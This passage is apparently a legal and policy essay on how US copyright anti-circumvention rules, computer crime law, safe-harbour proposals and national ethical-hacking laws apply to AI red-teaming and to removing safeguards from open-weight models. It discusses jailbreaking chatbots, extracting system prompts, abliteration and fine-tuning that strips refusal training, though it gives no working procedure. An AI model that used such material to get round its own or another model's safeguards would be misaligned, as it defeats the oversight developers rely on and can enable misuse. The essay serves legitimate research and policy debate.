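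The work involved is a further problem. Quick renewal has reduced it, but a new exemption still takes legal argument, evidence and more than a year of attention. Law school clinics have done much of this work for security researchers for free. An anonymous hobbyist who alters models at home is unlikely to find that help, and may not want to put their name on a federal petition.

The process also puts copyright officials in charge of questions that have little to do with copyright. Zambrano Ramos quotes the Librarian's own view that section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", and adds that the rulemaking has nearly reached the limits of what the statute allows. An AI statute could assign these questions to a better-qualified agency, but its drafters would still have to decide whether research is unlawful until an official permits it, as under section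 1201, or lawful unless it meets the definition of an offence. Under the second approach, researchers would not have to wait for permission, and the government would have to prove that a particular release was dangerous.

### The fight over medical device repair

For most of the rulemaking's history it was unclear whether anyone could challenge an exemption in court. A lawsuit over medical device repair settled the question. In 2021 the Librarian allowed people to circumvent the locks on medical device software for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Two manufacturers' trade associations sued in February 2022, arguing that the exemption let independent repair companies infringe the manufacturers' copyrights.

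A trial judge dismissed the case in 2023, reasoning that the Library of Congress is part of Congress, which is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people usually challenge federal rules. The Free State Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Affirms APA Reviewability of Copyright Exemptions Rules* (2024) reports that the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in June 2024 by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Neomi Rao. The court held that these exemptions can be challenged like other copyright rules.

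The manufacturers then lost on the substance, before the trial judge in July 2025 and in the D.C. Circuit on 1 September 2026. The second appeal opinion, by Judge Julianna Michelle Childs, appears in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The manufacturers had argued that a repair company using their repair software is using it for its intended purpose, and so does nothing new and cannot claim fair use. Childs answered that they had never shown the Librarian any evidence of a separate body of repair software. One of the associations had told the Copyright Office that the software had no market apart from the devices. On that record, the Librarian could reasonably conclude that the software's purpose was to run the machines, that repair was a different use, and that repair did not harm sales of the software.

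Childs stressed that this was not an infringement case. The court asked whether the Librarian's decision was reasonable, so it did not rule that repair is always fair use. The same deference would work against an AI researcher who challenged a refusal. Such a lawsuit could also outlast the decision it challenges, as this one did. The 2021 exemption had expired, and the Librarian had renewed it, almost two years before the final ruling.

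Gayed reports that eight weeks after the repair companies won in court, the Copyright Office declined to put their exemption through quick renewal, because one of the associations had now filed sworn statements that repair software is separate and that manufacturers sell it separately. In effect, the manufacturers had learned from the lawsuit what evidence they were missing. The repair companies must now defend their exemption through the full process.

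### The bill to put the Register in charge

H.R. 6028, a bill in Congress, would take the Copyright Office out of the Library of Congress's control and let the Register of Copyrights grant exemptions directly, after consulting the Commerce Department. Under the bill's text in the Congressional Record, *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026), the president would appoint the Register for ten years with the Senate's consent. Senior members of four congressional committees would first recommend three candidates, whom the president "may consider". Congressional leaders would choose the Librarian of Congress.

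The bill follows President Trump's dismissal in May 2025 of the Librarian, Carla Hayden, and then the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who challenged her dismissal in court. It would ratify everything the Copyright Office has done since 8 May 2025, when Hayden was dismissed, which would protect the Office's decisions from claims that the officials who made them lacked authority.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argued in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the change would make the Office more political and weaken the few checks on it. The effect on exemptions might be small in an ordinary year, because the Librarian usually accepts the Register's advice, and in 2024 accepted all of it. But the Librarian's review has occasionally changed the outcome. In 2010 the Librarian kept an exemption that let blind people use read-aloud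 software with e-books, although the Register had not recommended it. Under H.R. 6028 nobody could overrule the Register in this way. AI companies and their critics would also have more reason to lobby over the appointment of a Register who could decide alone whether researchers may break the encryption on a model.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on 8 June 2026, and the Senate received it the next day. LegiScan's *US HB6028* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

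## The AI research exemption refused in 2024 and the round that ends in 2027

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let researchers get past the safeguards of generative AI models to study their biases. Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice. Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably lawful, but advised against the exemption because she didn't think section 1201 was the obstacle.

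The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives her reasons and includes a rare official discussion of whether a model's refusals are an access control. But she limited her analysis to AI systems that companies run as online services, so it does not settle the question for downloaded weights.

### From bias to "trustworthiness"

Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research biases, such as racial and gender bias. The petition proposed no wording for the rule. Weiss submitted nothing in the first round of comments and did not take part in the hearings.

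Others took over the proposal and widened it. The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition of technology and security companies, argued that researchers should also be able to study other harmful outputs. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward hackers for reporting flaws, and the policy firm OpenPolicy agreed. They worried that the existing exemption for security research might not protect someone who tests whether a model discriminates against people looking for housing. The Council first called the wider subject "alignment" research, but adopted "trustworthiness" after a group of academics preferred it as a broader and more common term.

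The headline of IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) is slightly misleading because the existing exemption for security research remained in place after that round. Supporters wanted the proposed exemption mainly for research on harms that the existing one might not cover.

Three sets of opponents filed comments. ACT, a trade association for app developers, said the proposal had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". The bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the locks on films. Joint Creators II, a coalition of creative industry groups, said that the supporters had not identified any lock on a generative model, and that AI policy was too new for copyright officials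 to settle. The coalition and the disc licensors also argued that terms of use were the real obstacle to the research and that the rulemaking could not address them, a point Perlmutter eventually accepted.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each sent a letter stressing the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. Perlmutter agreed, but the value of the research could not by itself justify an exemption.

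### Which barriers were locks?

Perlmutter first narrowed the proposal to fit the evidence. She left out AI that does not generate content, because nobody had given an example of section 1201 hindering research on it. She kept the proposal's broad purpose. One study that the supporters cited had tested 13 kinds of forbidden request, from hate speech to legal opinions, using much the same methods for all of them.

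She then limited the class to systems that a company offers as an online service, where the researcher acts without the company's permission. The supporters had copied a condition from the security exemption, which requires researchers who test someone else's system to have authorisation from its owner or operator. That condition would have made the exemption pointless for online services, since a researcher with the company's permission does not need an exemption.

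The supporters had named three barriers: accounts, rate limits and guardrails.

A login that asks for a password is a clear example of an access control, and Perlmutter accepted that hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described much milder conduct. They logged in with valid passwords, either to accounts they had opened intending to break the terms of service or, after the company had banned them, to a new account or a colleague's. Most trial courts that have considered the question say this is not circumvention, and she agreed, though she added that she was not approving the conduct.

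A rate limit restricts how many requests a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter did not think it controlled access in the statutory sense, because it requires users to hold back, not to supply anything. Software that slows itself to stay under the limit is complying with it, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to write such software. The Council also mentioned researchers who send requests from changing internet addresses. Perlmutter doubted that this was circumvention either, though she called the record thin. She cited a 2016 ruling in which a federal court in Indiana rejected a claim over a block on traffic from certain cloud providers, because the defendants could reach the site through other providers.

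Guardrails were the barrier most relevant to safeguard removal. Perlmutter divided them into filters that screen prompts and answers, system prompts (hidden instructions that the company adds to a conversation), and alignment training, including the safety training that makes a model refuse requests. She concluded that none of these controls access, because none requires the user to apply information or a process to gain access, and an almost endless variety of prompts will produce an answer. The boundary between allowed and forbidden prompts is also blurred. In one study from the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing content even though nobody was trying to bypass them.

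She gave a second, independent reason that applied to jailbreaking. As far as the evidence showed, a system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt, so the user has not removed or disabled anything. If the company then punishes the user, it is enforcing its terms of service.

Her conclusion about filters could be challenged in California, where the Ninth Circuit accepted Blizzard's Warden as an access control. A judge there might not agree that a check stops being an access control just because most people pass it.

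### Lawful research, but the wrong obstacle

Perlmutter found that the research probably did not infringe copyright. She was not sure that the researchers had access to a protected work, since nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative models, and a person who types into a chatbot may never reach the model itself. She thought that if the research did copy something protected, all four factors that judges weigh in fair use cases would favour the researchers. The supporters had argued that researchers use the software to learn about its flaws, that it is functional code, that they reproduce very little of it, and that their papers do not compete with it.

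The petition failed because its supporters did not show that researchers could lawfully get the access they needed if section 1201 did not forbid circumvention. A company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend accounts, change the model halfway through a study or withhold technical details of its output, and an exemption would not prevent any of this. The supporters' evidence included a paper proposing that AI companies promise not to sue researchers, but its authors conceded that legal protection would not prevent a company from suspending an account.

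The U.S. Copyright Office found the same problem in their examples. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking experiments, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. Perlmutter accepted that suspensions and rate limits had held the team back, but the team did not say it would have bypassed them if the law had allowed it. In another case, Midjourney banned a researcher who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts, lost those and the subscription fees too, and still completed the project. Midjourney added a warning about "legal action" to its terms, but the warning did not single him out or mention section 1201.

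The academics also said that fear of liability was deterring research. Perlmutter did not require lawsuits or threatening letters as proof, but she gave weight to their absence, since she saw no objective reason to fear a claim and the supporters had not identified any project abandoned because of section 1201.

This standard disadvantages cautious researchers, who rarely announce that they dropped an idea on a lawyer's advice. Still, the supporters could have made a stronger case with a few sworn statements from AI researchers as specific as the one Niels Ferguson gave in Felten's case, which would have been difficult to dismiss as vague.

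Perlmutter also thought that granting the exemption could do harm, because it would imply that similar conduct outside its terms was illegal, when it probably was not. For instance, a rule that permitted only good-faith research might have made a hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity look more like a lawbreaker. She suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to return in the next round with better evidence.

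### The Commerce Department's disagreement

NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department's adviser on the rulemaking, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but acknowledged that several of the alleged locks did not seem to be locks. NTIA wanted the Copyright Office to say so explicitly if it refused the exemption for that reason, because the uncertainty itself burdened research.

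NTIA had also noticed that the rulemaking is flawed because neither side has much incentive to examine whether a lock exists. Supporters who proved that there is a lock would also prove that their current work is illegal, while opponents would be showing that everyone is free to do that work if they proved there isn't one.

NTIA and Perlmutter agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about jailbreaking a chatbot to make it reveal its system prompt. NTIA considered this circumvention if the company had trained the model to keep the prompt secret, while Perlmutter maintained that jailbreak prompts do not circumvent anything. System prompts were a better example than most because people at the company usually write them, so they could be copyrighted works, unlike the model's answers. The example has little bearing on open-weight models, since people who run a downloaded model can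 write their own system prompts.

NTIA's exemption would have let researchers act without the system owner's permission. Perlmutter said she would have "significant reservations" about that, because the researchers would be working on servers they had no legal right to access. Heavy use of a generative model is also expensive, and she thought the cost might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services.

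As a fallback, NTIA asked her to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some of this research, arguing that a discriminatory or infringing output might be a security flaw. She declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and she was not sure the evidence would have supported an expansion. The exemption also requires lawful acquisition or authorisation, which would have excluded most research on online services anyway. She did not rule out that a harmful output can be a security flaw, so a researcher who decrypts an open-weight model and relies on the security exemption can still make that argument.

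### Did she clear common research techniques?

Perlmutter thought section 1201 probably did not forbid several common techniques for research on online services: using valid accounts against a company's wishes, working around rate limits in the ways the supporters described, jailbreaking a model, and fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). But she based this view on the evidence filed in one round, and a court does not have to follow it. It also does not protect anyone from a claim for breach of contract or a charge under computer crime law.

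Perlmutter did not decide anything about research on downloaded weights. The supporters had cited studies of open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, but no case in which section 1201 had hindered one. The main study that the academics relied on suggested that open models were easier to research. Independent testing was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could run them locally without risking account termination. Perlmutter recognised that guardrails, unlike accounts and rate limits, might also be a barrier outside online services, but she found too little evidence to extend the class.

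Perlmutter's short passage on fine-tuning comes closest to addressing safeguard removal. The academics had cited a study showing that further training can degrade a model's alignment training, intentionally or not. She wrote that alignment training was "unlikely to be an effective control" because it does not require users to apply anything to gain access and because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

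The accident argument is less convincing because courts have protected locks that were very easy to break. Her other argument does not depend on the safeguard's strength, and it applies at least as well to a downloaded model, whose owner can already read and copy every weight.

Her comments on jailbreaking are less useful to someone who edits weights. She doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything because it leaves the safeguard in place. Abliteration removes the safeguard, so a person who alters a model has to rely entirely on the argument that trained refusal is not an access control.

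If that argument is right, it could help toolmakers more than an exemption, which would not cover trafficking (supplying tools to others). The ban on supplying tools that defeat access controls uses the same definition of an access control as the ban on circumventing them, so neither ban covers a tool that removes something else. The separate ban on tools that defeat copy controls has its own definition. Perlmutter's passage does not bind a judge, but a toolmaker's lawyer would cite it.

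### The round that ends in 2027

The next chance to ask for an exemption came in the summer of 2026, with petitions due on 24 August. The Copyright Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), it reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair. It sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and included the disputed repair exemption among them. Gayed counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions.

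Supporters must file their comments and evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The Office plans hearings for the spring, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

None of the exemptions in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* is specifically for AI safety or trustworthiness research, so a new one could come only through one of the ten classes. Gayed names some of them: captioning, disc playback, the removal of content recognition software from smart televisions, two classes for video games, and repair. None of these is about AI research, but a class Gayed doesn't name might be.

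The U.S. Copyright Office treats its classes as a starting point, so supporters can still use their comments to widen a related proposal, much as the Hacking Policy Council widened Weiss's. If no class can cover AI research, researchers could next petition in 2029 under the ordinary timetable, for an exemption that would begin in October 2030.

The notice also addresses AI in another context. Two existing exemptions let researchers at nonprofit universities break digital locks to analyse large collections of films or books. Gayed reports that the Office, in response to a publishers' association, confirmed that these researchers may also break locks to compile training data for AI models. This could help a university team test how a model behaves when dangerous material is missing from its training data, but it does not help anyone alter a finished model.

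### What a petition about open weights would have to prove

A petition about ordinary open weights would probably fail for the same reason as Weiss's. Editing a file that has no access control doesn't require an exemption. Researchers might prefer that the petition be denied, if the Register said explicitly that a downloaded model's trained refusals are not an access control. An exemption would protect only those who met its conditions and could suggest that everyone else was breaking the law.

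Petitioners would have a much better case if a model were encrypted, because decrypting a work without authority is plainly circumvention. They would have to show that encrypted models already hinder research or probably will before October 2030. To show future harm, they would need firmer evidence than a prediction, such as a developer's announcement that it will release its next model only in encrypted form.

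The petitioners would also have to describe model weights as some kind of copyrighted work, and opponents could dispute that weights are a computer program. Petitioners could instead ask for a class similar to the one in an existing exemption, which covers "compilations of data" generated by medical devices, and leave a court to decide whether copyright protects weights at all.

Fair use would be harder to establish than in 2024, when supporters said that researchers would reproduce only small portions of an AI system. Someone who decrypts a model and removes its safeguards copies the whole file and changes it. A licence that permits copying and modification would largely solve this, but a developer that encrypts its weights is unlikely to offer one. The developer could also argue that a leaked copy would destroy its market. The petitioners could respond by accepting conditions, such as keeping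 the decrypted copy offline and never distributing it. Researchers in the 2024 record had taken comparable precautions when they published, such as shortening harmful outputs or giving only a few examples.

They would have a stronger case on causation than Weiss did. When a model is on a researcher's own computer, its developer cannot suspend an account or change the model mid-study, so the practical obstacles that defeated the 2024 petition largely disappear. Researchers could also easily prove that they acquired the model lawfully. Opponents would still blame the licence, as they blamed terms of service in 2024. NTIA has already answered that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so an exemption can help even when the contract remains.

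Finally, the petition would need evidence from people whose work section 1201 had affected. A sworn statement could name the model, the encryption, the experiment the researcher wanted to run and the legal advice that stopped it. A threatening letter from a developer would also help, but only if it invoked section 1201. Meta's notice to the Heretic project does not clearly qualify, because its legal claims are not public and the models were not encrypted.

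## Legal protection for good-faith hackers and its extension to AI testing

Computer crime law protects computers themselves, while Section 1201 protects digital locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers worried about computer crime law long before anyone tested chatbots, because someone who discovers that a hospital's network is open to intruders may have committed an offence in finding out. In recent years several governments have promised not to prosecute such researchers, or have changed the law to protect them, usually if they report the flaw and do no damage. AI researchers have asked model developers for similar promises.

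These protections help someone who tests a chatbot on a company's server much more than someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. The second person needs no permission to use their own computer and faces legal risk mainly for what they publish.

### Unauthorised access and *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, so a company can sue a researcher even when no prosecutor would bring charges.

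For years, courts disagreed about whether people violated anti-hacking law if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. If breaking a rule about computer use was enough to violate the law, an employee who checked sports scores at work might be committing a crime.

The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. In 2021 it held by 6–3 that he had not violated the Act, because his job entitled him to use the database, as *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* explains. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, describes the ruling as a firm rejection of the Justice Department's position. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves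 Security Research from the CFAA*, called for "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either may or may not enter a given part of a computer, regardless of motive.

Barrett did not decide whether the gate must be technical, such as a password, or can also be a term in a contract. Suppose a subscriber jailbreaks a company's chatbot against its terms of service. The subscriber seems to have entered through an open gate and broken a rule inside, but the company could argue that its terms had closed the gate to anyone who jailbreaks. OpenAI has already alleged, in response to a lawsuit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking, an example cited in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

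### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. The policy, in chapter *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors, uses the definition that the Register of Copyrights had recommended for the copyright exemption. It covers testing done solely to find or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote safety. It does not cover looking for flaws in order to extort a product's owner.

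The policy also settles much of what Barrett left open, at least for federal prosecutors. They may not charge someone merely for breaking the terms of a website that anyone can join, such as by using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms. To charge someone with exceeding authorised access, they must show that code or configuration, rather than a contract, divided the computer into areas and that the person knowingly entered a forbidden one. However, a company can withdraw permission by sending an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who kept testing a chatbot after receiving one would have to rely on the good-faith rule alone.

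The policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and the Department of Justice can change it at any time. A legal analysis on JD Supra pointed out that it has no effect on civil claims, so companies can still sue. State prosecutors, who enforce state computer crime laws, do not have to follow it. The policy may not have changed much in practice, since the department said when announcing it that it had "never been interested" in prosecuting such research.

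AI researchers face a further difficulty because the definition requires a security flaw, and a test for bias may not involve one. After the 2024 copyright decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that the department had still issued no such guidance as of early 2026. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told the site that the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

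### Belgium, Portugal and Britain

Legislation offers researchers firmer protection than a prosecutors' manual. Belgium has protected ethical hackers from criminal liability since 15 February 2023, even when the organisation they tested never consented, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). A law in force since 18 October 2024 kept the original conditions and clarified them. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the government agency that receives the reports, gives the main conditions as follows:

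- researchers may do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that a flaw exists and report it;
- they must not intend fraud or harm, or try to make money from the discovery unless the organisation agreed to a reward beforehand;
- they must send the organisation and the agency a short notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full one within 72 hours;
- they may not publish details of the flaw, or of whom it affects, without the agency's consent;
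- they need a written agreement before they test certain bodies, including the police, the defence ministry and the intelligence services.

A researcher who formally asks the agency for permission to publish and gets no answer within 90 days may assume that it has no objection. Courts ultimately decide whether someone met the conditions. The protection applies only in Belgium, so a Belgian who tests a server in Ohio has only the protection of American law.

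Valéry Vander Geeten, a legal officer at the agency, told The Daily Swig that Belgium's policy was the most comprehensive in the EU (*New legal protections for security researchers could be the strongest*). He said that prosecutors in the Netherlands had only indicated that they would not prosecute ethical hackers, and that Lithuania protected only research on critical infrastructure. He was comparing his own agency's work with that of other countries, and Portugal had not yet legislated.

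Portugal published its law on 4 December 2025, and Cruz Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*, says it took effect on 3 April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists the conditions. Researchers must act proportionately and must not seek economic advantage, disrupt a service or violate data protection law. They must not use phishing or denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system with traffic). Researchers must report the flaw to the system's owner or manager and to a public authority, and keep it confidential in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine names the data protection regulator as that authority, while Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* names the national cybersecurity centre. Within 10 days of the flaw being fixed, researchers must delete the data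 they collected.

Britain has promised to reform its Computer Misuse Act but has not yet done so. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government would add a defence for researchers. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, assigned the reform to a National Security Bill. Peers were still pressing for it afterwards in a debate on a different bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

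The proposed defence is very narrow. People briefed on it told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that it would cover only scanning, or checking internet-connected systems for signs of weakness. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real, although system owners routinely want proof before they act. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold it. They would also have to do the tests themselves, which leaves it unclear whether they could use automated AI tools. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. If this version becomes law, most British researchers will remain as legally exposed as they are now.

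### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

The Belgian and Portuguese rules build on a custom called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period, usually 90 days. Customers install the fix before most attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline pressures vendors to act, because they have sometimes ignored private reports.

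Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and promise not to sue those who take part. These promises matter legally because accessing a system is an offence only without the owner's permission, so a company that authorises a test in advance removes the basis for most access claims, including its own. GitHub, for example, promises not to take legal action over good-faith violations of its bounty policy.

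The wording of the promise determines how much a researcher can rely on it. HackerOne, which offers its customers a standard text, recommends that protection apply automatically, without the researcher having to accept special terms first. It also advises that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith or be able to withdraw protection afterwards. This advice is sound, because a researcher gains little from a promise that the company can cancel after seeing an embarrassing result. HackerOne does earn its money from these programmes, however, so it has reason to want them widely used.

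### What AI researchers asked for

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments to protect research into any behaviour their usage policies forbid, including hateful or abusive output. They wanted this broader protection because existing promises mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as those that give access to somebody else's account.

Under the first commitment, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that conflicted with the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

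The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts, which a company could still suspend after promising not to sue. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeals process after a suspension.

One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards, so a fraudster would gain nothing by claiming it. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious requests are still arriving. University approval would help the company decide, but it would leave out most independent researchers.

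The evidence that researchers needed these commitments was largely anecdotal. Longpre and coauthors drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They said they knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but could not describe most of them without exposing the people involved. They acknowledged that their sample left out researchers whom the risk had deterred altogether. They also observed that, without clear guidance, some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, so other teams could not reproduce the work and the public heard about it late or not at all.

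In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic, by contrast, reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI found in a February 2025 brief that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published that year by Longpre and others, called for a stronger system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI.

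HackerOne released its own text for AI research on 20 January 2026 and lists that paper among the recommendations behind it. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts the text recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The text covers AI-specific testing, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Companies can adopt it with or without HackerOne's separate text for conventional security research, or adopt only the latter. The announcement did not name any company that had adopted the AI text.

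The leading AI companies still prefer arrangements that they control. CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that OpenAI chose members of its testing network by application and commissioned their work, which for some came to only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI had a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic asked outside researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw, and not to reveal that the flaw existed until the company gave notice. It said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing, which is a normal request from a company that can fix its model on its own servers.

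### When the model is on the researcher's own computer

The CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to computers. A university researcher who downloads Llama and removes its safeguards on a laboratory computer doesn't need Meta's permission to use that computer, so a defence to unauthorised access would not help. The researcher may have broken Meta's licence, but that is a matter of contract and perhaps copyright.

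There are exceptions. A person who gets a gated model by breaking into someone else's account has committed an ordinary access offence. A researcher who tests an altered model's hacking skills on a stranger's server has also committed one, because they are responsible for an attack they knowingly launch. Someone who rents a cloud machine for the work has permission to use it, though the provider's terms may forbid the experiment. None of these cases depends on the removal of the safeguards.

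HackerOne's text fits open weights poorly because it applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Meta does not control a copy of Llama on a university's computer, and it is doubtful that Meta legally owns the weights. A company could solve this by stating that its promise covers downloaded copies of its models.

The waiver of terms of use, one part of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, would be useful to researchers who work on downloaded models. If Meta exempted good-faith research from the Llama 4 policy's ban on removing safety measures, the university researcher could measure refusal rates before and after removing them without breaching the licence. The waiver could be limited to private testing and publication of the results, so Meta could still object to anyone who uploaded the altered model. Meta would lose little protection, since anyone who intends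 to misuse the model will ignore the clause.

### What a delay would achieve

Coordinated disclosure works when a vendor can use the waiting period to protect people. Some rules depend explicitly on a fix. IBM (2025) asks researchers to wait until at least 30 days after a fix is available, and Portugal's 10-day period for deleting data begins once the owner has fixed the flaw. If a researcher reports a way to remove a released model's safeguards, the developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so under a rule like IBM's, the researcher might never be free to publish.

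A fixed period of 90 days avoids that problem but still achieves little for those copies, which will be as easy to alter afterward as before. Meanwhile, companies that use the model may keep assuming that its refusals are harder to remove than they are. Belgium's rules would be even worse for a researcher working at home, who would need a government agency's consent to publish the details in return for immunity from an offence they had not committed. Fortunately, the procedure is voluntary.

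Reporting to the developer can still be worthwhile, because the company may be about to release another model. If a researcher finds a way to defeat a new kind of training that is meant to resist tampering, and the company plans to rely on it, a private warning could lead the company to filter dangerous material out of the training data, postpone the release, or keep the weights closed. OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss without its refusals contributed to the company's release decision in this way. The same finding would be much less useful to the company a week after release.

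A researcher who finds altered models that are unusually capable of helping with an attack can also warn the host, which can then review those files before a paper draws attention to them. Companies that build products on the original model may want notice too, so that they have time to add a separate filter.

A reasonable notice period depends on whether the developer can act on the finding. Showing that another model's refusals are easy to remove hardly justifies delaying publication, since developers have known about this weakness for years. A new method that defeats an unreleased defence might justify several weeks. Any notice period should have an end date, and the developer should not be able to veto publication, because it has a commercial interest in keeping quiet about a safeguard that doesn't work.

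### Publication and later misuse

The main legal risk for someone working on open weights begins when they release something. Suppose the university researcher publishes a tool for removing safeguards, and a stranger uses it to make a model that helps with fraud. Meta's promise not to sue would not bind the victim, a prosecutor, or another developer whose model the tool also alters. Under HackerOne's text, a company commits to supporting researchers against claims by others, but the announcement does not mention paying their damages. The 2022 charging policy covers only CFAA charges, so it would not prevent a prosecution for helping with the fraud.

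In the United States, prosecuting a researcher as an accomplice to a fraud committed using their published work would usually fail. Accomplice liability generally requires intent to help the crime succeed, and a researcher who publishes for other scientists has no such intent. A victim who sued the researcher for negligence would also have difficulty, because the fraudster's own decision to commit the crime came between the publication and the loss. A person who sells an altered model and advertises it to fraudsters would be much easier to prosecute, because the advertising suggests an intent to help them commit fraud.

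British law could reach somewhat further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used to commit a computer crime, even if the supplier never enters anyone else's computer. A general-purpose tool for removing safeguards has many harmless uses, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that its author held that belief. They would have a better case against someone who uploaded a model altered and further trained to write malware. The government's proposed defence would help neither of them, because it covers only scanning. Belgian law does protect hacking tools, but only when making or possessing the tool was a proportionate part of finding and reporting a flaw.

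The definition of good-faith research becomes harder to satisfy as the released material becomes easier to use. It requires the researcher to avoid harm and to use the results primarily to promote safety. A report of refusal rates easily meets both requirements, and a paper that describes a method usually does if it aims to help people build better defences. Publicly uploading an altered model is hard to fit within the definition, even if the uploader meant it for colleagues, because the uploader cannot control who uses it or what for. Sharing it privately with the colleagues' laboratory would serve them just as well and leave the researcher in a much stronger position.

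## Laws aimed at altered AI models in Britain, the European Union and the United States

Copyright and computer crime laws apply to altered models only indirectly, but newer laws regulate AI models directly. Britain has created an offence covering models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The European Union places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and on a few of the people who modify them. California and New York regulate only the companies that train the largest models. None of these laws makes it an offence simply to stop a language model from refusing requests.

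### Britain's offence of making an abuse-image generator

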